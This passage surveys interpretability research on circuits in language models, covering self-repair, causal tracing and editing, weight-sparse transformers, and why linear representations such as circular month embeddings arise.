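Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when they ablate every head outside $C$. They ablate a head by replacing its output with its average over the three-name sentences, because later components may depend on that average and zeroing the output gave noisy results.

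A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, is small. For the 26 heads this gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

A circuit is complete if it also responds to damage as the whole model does. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

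$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the experimenter also removes $K$. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that whole circuit, removing it leaves nothing in $C$, while the model still succeeds through the other copy. The score is then large and reveals the omission.

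A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit passed this test, though some changed the result by only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

The circuit did less well on the completeness test. There are too many sets $K$ to try them all. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small scores, but a search for the worst case found sets with scores up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Removing one of these sets from both the circuit and the model therefore affected the two very differently. A smaller circuit without the negative name movers and the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so measuring faithfulness could not show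 that those heads were missing.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Many heads in the later layers showed it, though it was usually incomplete.

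Self-repair is a problem for any method that ablates one component at a time. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds 3 only if A is missing. Removing either head alone leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, but removing both lowers the score by 3. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component only in the intact model.

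To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues first ablate a known set of heads and then check which other heads have become more important. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so these eight stand in for the name movers in particular. Adding the heads found by this method to an incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the method requires researchers to know the primary heads already.

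Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such heads switch on when others fail. They argue that the heads counteract the primary component all the time and stop when it is ablated. If head A adds 3 and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever A adds, the two together contribute 1.5. Removing A therefore lowers the total by only 1.5, not 3, which looks like a repair even though the counterweight has followed the same rule throughout.

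To separate the two accounts, Ahmad and colleagues varied a component's signal gradually instead of deleting it. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model they found one or two neurons with a large effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the two statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. If a later component switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

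$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is how much component $r$ supports the right verdict, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of that support that does not depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

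Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. One mechanism also may not explain all self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to the two negative name movers, and reports that the backup heads work in a qualitatively different way. Either way, the effect of ablating a component combines its own contribution with the resulting changes in everything that depends on it.

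The same experiments also provide some of the more striking evidence for locality. In Llama 3 8B, setting a single neuron to the value it takes for the opposite statement lowered the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53 per cent. Making the same change to every component would reverse the margin, a fall of 200 per cent, so the neuron accounts for about a quarter of the possible change.

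### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each part of this network with everything else deleted and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

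The function of each circuit's neurons was also ambiguous. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. On average, 536 different assignments of logic gates to a circuit's neurons matched the neurons' activations. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables when the neurons' activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

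As the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. The problem may also be smaller in language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model has to use the same components for a very large number of tasks, which may leave less room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

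*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that some very different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small remaining difference does not change the answer. The proof covers only faithfulness, so a circuit that matches the model's output by numerical coincidence could still fail a completeness test.

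A model can also use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks in three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. For indirect object identification, all three models had pairs in which neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. A circuit for "the indirect-object task" may therefore cover only one family of sentences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites further examples, including parallel pathways in Llama 2 7B that write the same answer at the same time. But it also cites evidence that Gemma 2B uses much the same circuit for subject–verb agreement in English and in Spanish.

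### Whether different abilities use different circuits

Components that appear in the circuit for every task reveal little about any one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested for this overlap in five models. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits for different examples of a task were largely the same, and ablating the shared components did more damage than ablating a random set of equal size. But the circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped heavily, because they consisted of largely the same MLP blocks. When the units were single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next.

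Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano reached a more favourable result in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026) by comparing connections. Their question comes from neuroscience, where patients with severe language impairments can sometimes still do arithmetic. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they estimated the importance of each connection between attention heads and MLP blocks by multiplying the change in the sending component's output between two versions of a prompt by the answer's sensitivity to that change. They kept the top 2.5 or 5 per cent of connections, or as many as the circuit needed to be 85 per cent faithful.

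Their prompts separate the ability a task requires from the words it uses. The models used similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", which are the same calculation written differently. They used a different circuit to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, which doesn't require the calculation. They also used different circuits to work out which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first and which word heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence, although linguists have long compared these two kinds of structure.

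Kisako and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found for one task could carry out another, and concluded that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate. This is compatible with the heavy overlap between components in the other study, because two tasks can use the same MLP blocks but different connections between them. However, the importance scores are approximations, and the circuits are small because the researchers chose to keep only the top 5 per cent of connections.

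### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps researchers decide where to change it. It used causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues had used to locate facts. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter then adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". Next, the experimenter copies the original activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. The layers that restore it best seem to store the fact.

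Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer. They chose early-to-middle layers partly because causal tracing indicated that, on average, facts were stored there. Hase and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly. Many of these facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit.

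Causal tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that seemed to be stored there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For these, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is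 almost the same task as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that causal tracing mislocates the information, but their result removes a common argument for locality. Researchers often check that they have found the right component by changing it and seeing whether behaviour changes as expected. If changing many other components works equally well, a successful edit does not show that the chosen component is the right one.

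### Attention architecture and the number of heads

Circuits are also more concentrated in some models than in others, and size does not seem to be the main reason. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them to save memory (grouped query attention). Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, always taking the most damaging one next, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual recall and induction, in which the model sees a random sequence that contains "A B" and has to predict B when A appears again.

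| Number of heads removed for 80% damage | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | cannot do the task | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts known to all models in the family | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts known to the model itself | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At about 1.4 billion parameters, the counts are 22 heads versus 6 for induction and 50 versus 1 for the shared facts. Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture predicts concentration better than model size does. The figure of 1 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model is uncertain because the paper reports eight removals for factual recall in its text but one in its table.

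Venkatesh acknowledges that the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. The factual recall prompts differed too. Pythia completed plain sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions, and the set of shared facts was different for each family. A fair test would require training matched models with and without shared keys and values.

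The number of removals also depends on what is removed each time. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the twelve heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values, so zeroing one shared set of values disables six heads. If each of the six removals in the induction test did this, together they could have disabled up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia.

A large effect also does not show that a head is specific to the task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in layer 0, the first layer, for both indirect objects and factual recall. Later layers build on that layer, so removing a head there may damage the processing of text in general. As a control for the indirect-object task, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that the critical head is important, but a middle-layer head is a poor comparison for one in the first layer. It would be more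 informative to measure how much removing the critical head harms the prediction of ordinary text. In the smallest Pythia model, by contrast, factual recall did not fall by 80 per cent until Venkatesh had removed 135 of its 144 heads.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also train models in ways that encourage locality. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A neuron with few non-zero weights can read from and write to only a few places, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

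Gao and colleagues start training with an ordinary dense network. After every step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduce the number they keep. A zeroed weight still receives gradient updates, so it can become non-zero again if it becomes useful. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Gao and colleagues also limit the activations mildly, leaving about one in four non-zero at each point where they apply the limit.

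To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They attached an on–off switch to every neuron and to every channel (a single coordinate) in the attention modules and the residual stream. Switching a unit off fixes it at its average activation. They trained the switches to keep as few units as possible while reaching a set level of performance. A circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights that connect the remaining units.

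Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance on code. Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and performance dropped severely when only the circuit was removed.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. For nested lists, another model averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models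 of similar ability. The dense models may use a similar method, although other methods could also fail on long lists.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both simplicity and capability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some units in the circuits for harder tasks still have several functions. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a larger model, with 416 million parameters, but a much milder constraint, with one weight in ten kept even in the sparsest version.

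### Bridges to dense models, and a test of single weights

Sparse models need too much compute to replace ordinary ones, so Gao and colleagues tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They linked the two models with a bridge before each attention module and MLP block. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps, one converting the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and the other converting them back. They trained the sparse model and bridges so that the conversions are accurate and a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with the same result.

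In one test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues changed the unit in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark, then used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The training also forces the two models to correspond, so a working bridge shows that the dense model's activations can be described sparsely, but it doesn't show that the dense model itself has small circuits.

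A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable role across all of a model's training data. They set the weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 210".

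A good rule covers the positions where the weight matters, and it has to pass two checks. When the weight is set to zero everywhere except where the rule applies, the model's performance should recover almost completely. When the weight is set to zero only where the rule applies, performance should hardly recover at all. The second check, together with a requirement that the rule apply to at most half of all positions, excludes rules that pass the first check by covering nearly every position. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule also passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

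By this standard, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from the MLP blocks of one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models were interpretable, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on different data. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture and the same training stories, the figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but most of the non-zero weights still fail the test. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

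### What sparse training implies about ordinary models

The sixteenfold gap is evidence that gradient descent on prediction error alone does not tend to produce small circuits of neurons and channels, since the constraint would otherwise have made little difference. One possible reason, suggested by the large amount of extra computation that sparse models need, is that a network performs better for a given amount of computation when many weights share the work, as the superposition argument also implies. But Gao and colleagues note that their method leaves many neurons permanently inactive and that current hardware handles scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Some of the extra computation is therefore due to the tools, and the factor of 100 to 1,000 does not measure how much locality requires in principle.

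The comparison also depends on the coordinates used to count connections. Suppose one neuron writes to one channel of a residual stream with 2,048 channels. If we rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the network computes the same function (leaving aside some details of normalisation), but the neuron now has 2,048 connections to the stream instead of one. Sparse training makes the existing coordinates meaningful by penalising every other choice, but dense training does not, so a dense network could contain a simple circuit that looks large in its own coordinates.

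Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, looked for better units in models that are already trained. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit, which reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Researchers can ablate these units as they would neurons. Circuits built from these units needed fewer connections than circuits from methods that train a separate replacement for part of the model, when both replacements were equally accurate. This held in GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. The decomposition also used less than 1 per cent as much data as those methods. Ordinary weights therefore have a sparser description than their coordinates suggest, although the method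 looks only for sparse descriptions. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 weight matrices in GPT-2 small at once, they also fine-tuned the non-zero values, because errors in the individual matrices can add up.

Other researchers would rather change the architecture than search for better units. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that a mechanistic explanation has to assign each function to a part of the system, so systems that allow this are easier to explain. They describe a training method by Liu and colleagues that gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections. It made small networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but it has worked only on small tasks, and the positions have no physical meaning. Seet and colleagues therefore propose brain-like hardware in which communication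 between distant parts is slow and each part does more of the processing itself. They expect this hardware to suit small datasets, but doubt that companies would adopt it for interpretability unless it also saved energy.

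## Explanations of linear structure from the training objective, the data and the architecture

Neither the loss nor gradient descent directly rewards linear representations, so there must be some other reason why they are common in trained models. Researchers have looked for it in the next-word prediction objective, the statistics of text, and the way a transformer's parts are connected.

### Concepts as hidden variables

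*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simplified language in which each word is defined by a yes or no for every concept. "Queen", for example, would be royal and female. A context settles some of the next word's concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is female. The probability of each next word depends only on the settled concepts.

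The model has a vector $f(d)$ for each context $d$ and a vector $g(c)$ for each word $c$. The word's score is the dot product of the two vectors, as in the setup of Park and colleagues. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word.

Suppose that being female is independent of every other concept. Then, in any context that doesn't determine whether the person is female, the odds of "queen" against "king" are the same as the odds of "woman" against "man". The logarithm of these odds is the dot product of the context vector $f(d)$ with the difference between the two word vectors. The differences queen − king and woman − man therefore have the same dot product with every such context vector, so they are identical within the space that those context vectors span.

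This argument does not cover the rest of the space, and independence is a strong assumption, since occupation words, for instance, are not equally male and female in real text. If a concept depends directly on $n$ others, Jiang and colleagues can only prove that its difference vectors lie in a subspace of at most $2^n$ dimensions, or eight when $n = 3$. The proof also assumes that the learned odds match for words that the context rules out, such as "woman" against "man" after a context that requires royalty, even though the data contain no odds to learn in such cases.

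### How gradient descent chooses among equally good solutions

Jiang and colleagues' second argument uses the contexts that do settle the concept. If a context has established that the ruler is female, "king" has probability zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training can always reduce the loss by moving the scores of "queen" and "king" further apart. Jiang and colleagues reduce this to a simpler loss:

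$$L(v) = \exp(-v^\top w_1) + \exp(v^\top w_0)$$

$v$ is the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", $w_1$ is the vector of a context that specifies the concept as female, and $w_0$ is the vector of one that specifies it as male. Many directions for $v$ can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss doesn't determine which one a trained model will have, but gradient descent leads to a particular one. Researchers call this an implicit bias, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure.

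A small example shows where the preference comes from. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_0 = (0, -1)$, so that the loss is $e^{-v_1} + e^{-v_2}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the coordinates of $v$. Gradient descent increases each coordinate at a rate equal to its own term in the loss. If $v$ starts at $(3, 0)$, the first coordinate grows at a rate of 0.05 and the second at a rate of 1, so the second catches up. With very small steps, the vector after a training time $t$ is

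$$v(t) = \left(\ln(t + e^3),\ \ln(t + 1)\right)$$

At $t = 100$ this is $(4.79, 4.62)$, almost exactly on the diagonal. A vector that starts at $(0, 3)$ approaches the diagonal from the other side. The two vectors start at right angles, but by $t = 100$ their cosine similarity is 0.999.

The diagonal is the max-margin direction. Among vectors of a fixed length, it makes the smaller of $v^\top w_1$ and $-v^\top w_0$ as large as possible, so the less certain prediction is as certain as it can be. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on losses of this kind converges to the max-margin direction whenever some direction classifies every example correctly. In Jiang and colleagues' simplified problem, the same two contexts apply to queen − king and woman − man, so both differences converge to the same direction.

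If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles with suitably equal lengths, the word differences also align with $w_1 - w_0$, which is $(1, 1)$ in the example. The same direction would then work for both reading a concept and steering it. Park and colleagues had shown that the objective leaves such angles undetermined, so if real models have this property, it must come from the training procedure.

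However, much of the conclusion depends on the choice of contexts. The problem is the same for every pair of words because the simplified loss includes only contexts that settle one concept and leave all the others open. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three concepts in which every context settles the first two together. The direction of the second concept then depends on the value of the first, so the second has no single direction. Real contexts usually settle many things at once and seldom make a word strictly impossible. If the correct odds between two words are finite, the best difference between their scores is also finite, and the vectors need not grow until the max-margin direction dominates.

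In simulations, the result also held in cases the proofs do not cover. Jiang and colleagues trained models on randomly generated languages with three to seven concepts that depended on one another, so the argument from independence did not apply. Difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more, both among words and among contexts. But these models were lookup tables with a freely adjustable vector for every word and every context, whereas a transformer computes context vectors through many layers that all contexts share.

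The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Jiang and colleagues averaged the differences between Llama 2 7B's context vectors for passages from French and Spanish books. Of the 27 concept directions they estimated from word vectors, the one for French and Spanish was the most similar to this average, as the theory predicts, but the cosine similarity was below 0.4.

### Directions in the statistics of word pairs

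Jiang and colleagues assume that language consists of concepts, whereas research on word embeddings starts from counts of which words occur near each other. The 2013 algorithm word2vec gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors so that words that often occur together have large dot products. Analogies appear in the resulting vectors even though they are not part of the training objective.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec exactly. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. The important quantity is how far a pair departs from chance:

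$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

Words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have an entry of 0. The entry is 1 if they occur together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. If all pairs have equal weight in training, the loss is, up to constants,

$$\left\| WW^\top - M^\star \right\|^2$$

The rows of $W$ are the word vectors, so $WW^\top$ is the table of all their dot products. Training adjusts $W$ to bring this table close to $M^\star$. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, an exact match is impossible, and the best approximation keeps the 200 strongest patterns in $M^\star$. These patterns are eigenvectors, each a list with one number per word, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures the strength of pattern $k$.

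The solution also gives the order in which the model learns them. If $x_k$ is the size of pattern $k$ in the word vectors, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k(\lambda_k - x_k)$$

Each pattern grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at $\lambda_k$. Starting from a size of 0.001, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 reaches half its final size at time 0.92, and one with an eigenvalue of 1 does so at time 6.9. The first pattern has nearly finished growing before the second becomes noticeable. The text therefore determines which directions the model learns, how large they become and when they appear.

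On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the strongest patterns corresponded to recognisable topics. The first was close to personal names, the second to words about government and the third to words about geography, but the hundredth had no clear topic. Word vectors calculated from $M^\star$ without training scored 66.3 per cent on a standard set of analogies, against 68.0 per cent for word2vec. In an older theory, word2vec's target is the logarithm of $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$, but the best 200-dimensional approximation to that table scores only 8.4 per cent. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so most of the approximation's capacity goes to fitting those pairs.

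The proof explains which directions make up word vectors, but not why the vectors are sums of directions, since any set of vectors can be written as sums of its principal components. The directions it identifies are topics, whereas interpretability researchers usually want more abstract concepts such as gender or tense. Karkada and colleagues studied these concepts experimentally and found that the differences between paired words, such as "went" and "going", consist of a shared part, concentrated in a few strong patterns, and a remainder that looks random. As the model learns more patterns, the shared part first becomes clearer, but later the randomness begins to obscure it. On this account, a linear direction for tense is an average of these differences, and how clearly such an average stands out from the noise varies between concepts.

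The theory's main simplifications are that it approximates the loss for small vectors, gives all pairs equal weight, uses the same vector for a word in both of its roles, and assumes tiny starting values. The researchers also extend the theory from specially chosen starting vectors to random ones, using a derivation that they believe they could make rigorous but that is not yet a complete proof. The order of learning depends on such details. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which also finds concepts in the principal components of text statistics, shows that a simplified next-word model learns all the patterns at the same time under one weighted version of the squared loss.

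### Why twelve months form a circle

The same matrix can explain the circles that researchers have found in language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the gap between them. January and March, for example, occur together about as often as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves that frequency roughly the same.

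Number the months from 0 to 11 and write $c(g)$ for the entry of $M^\star$ for two months that are $g$ months apart, going round the year. Each row of the table is then the row above it, shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, multiply the matrix by a list whose entry for month $j$ is $\cos(2\pi kj/12)$, a wave that completes $k$ cycles per year. The result for month $i$ is

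$$\sum_g c(g)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i-g)}{12} = \cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}\,\sum_g c(g)\cos\frac{2\pi kg}{12}$$

where $g$ runs over all twelve shifts. The sine terms cancel because a gap of two months forwards has the same entry as a gap of two months backwards. The matrix has returned the same wave multiplied by a number, which is the eigenvalue. The same calculation works for sines, so waves come in pairs with equal eigenvalues.

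As a made-up example, let $c$ be 1 for a month paired with itself and halve with each month of distance, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the variation between months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

There is also a constant pattern, which is the same for every month and disappears when we subtract the average. The two strongest remaining patterns are the cosine and sine with one cycle per year. A month's coordinates in these two directions are proportional to

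$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

so January lies at $(1, 0)$, April at $(0, 1)$, July at $(-1, 0)$ and October at $(0, -1)$. The faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions.

Besides symmetry, the familiar circle of months in calendar order requires months to occur together less often the further apart they are. On Wikipedia they do, and the decline is roughly exponential. If each month instead occurred only with those three or six months away, as dates in quarterly reports might, the data would still be symmetric, but the strongest waves would have four cycles per year. The twelve months would then collapse into three points, with January, April, July and October in the same place.

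Gupta and colleagues found that the space between neighbouring weekdays represents nothing, but they did not explain why the weekdays lie in order around a circle. The theory also explains this order without requiring the model to use the space between them.

### Years, places and deleted sentences

For historical years, which do not wrap around, Karkada and colleagues derive open curves made of similar waves. The word vectors for years on Wikipedia follow these curves, except for kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry fails because so many articles discuss the same few years. A linear probe can still read the year from such a curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Each additional wave makes the reading more precise. In the limit of many evenly spaced points, the theory gives an upper bound on the squared error that falls roughly as $1/r$ for a one-dimensional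 quantity, where $r$ is the number of waves, and as $1/\sqrt{r}$ for positions on a map. A successful probe for dates or coordinates is therefore no evidence that the model stores them along straight lines.

Setting all the month–month entries of $M^\star$ to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, tests whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because the rest of the vocabulary also contains information about the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

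If $N$ words depend on the season, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$. Deleting the entries for pairs of months changes only 144 numbers, so its effect on the leading waves becomes negligible as $N$ grows. This suggests that the cause is a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once. Korchinski and colleagues (2025) give a similar account of analogies, in which several weakly related yes-or-no variables affect which words occur together and so make vector differences parallel.

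The theory's predictions also match activations in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, for months, years and US states. But the proofs apply to word embeddings, which learn only from pairs of words, and the transformer's activations match the predictions only in shape. Even for word embeddings, the theory usually gets the overall size of the patterns wrong, although it predicts their relative sizes well. It also does not cover hierarchies, such as the relation between "dog" and "animal".

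### Frequent facts and rare ones

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training data influences how linearly language models represent relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A relation counts as linear if a single linear map turns the middle-layer vector of each subject, such as "France", into the last-layer vector of its object, "Paris". The quality of these maps correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training data. Linear maps appeared consistently above a threshold of 1,000 to 2,000 co-occurrences for GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and about 4,400 for the smaller OLMo 1B.

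A model can also answer accurately about a relation that is not linear in this sense. The model named stars' constellations with 84 per cent accuracy, but edits based on the linear map changed its answer as intended only 44 per cent of the time. So whether the model learns a fact does not fully explain how the frequency of a pair affects linearity.

These results fit the theory of word embeddings less well than they seem to. The entries of $M^\star$ are ratios, so a pair of rare words and a pair of common words have the same entry if both occur together three times as often as chance predicts, even if the second pair is a thousand times as frequent. The exact solution therefore does not depend on the absolute number of co-occurrences, which is the best predictor in the language models. One likely reason is that ordinary training gives frequent pairs more weight, while the exact solution requires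 equal weights. With arbitrary weights, finding the best approximation is computationally intractable in general, and the solution for word2vec does not extend to that case.

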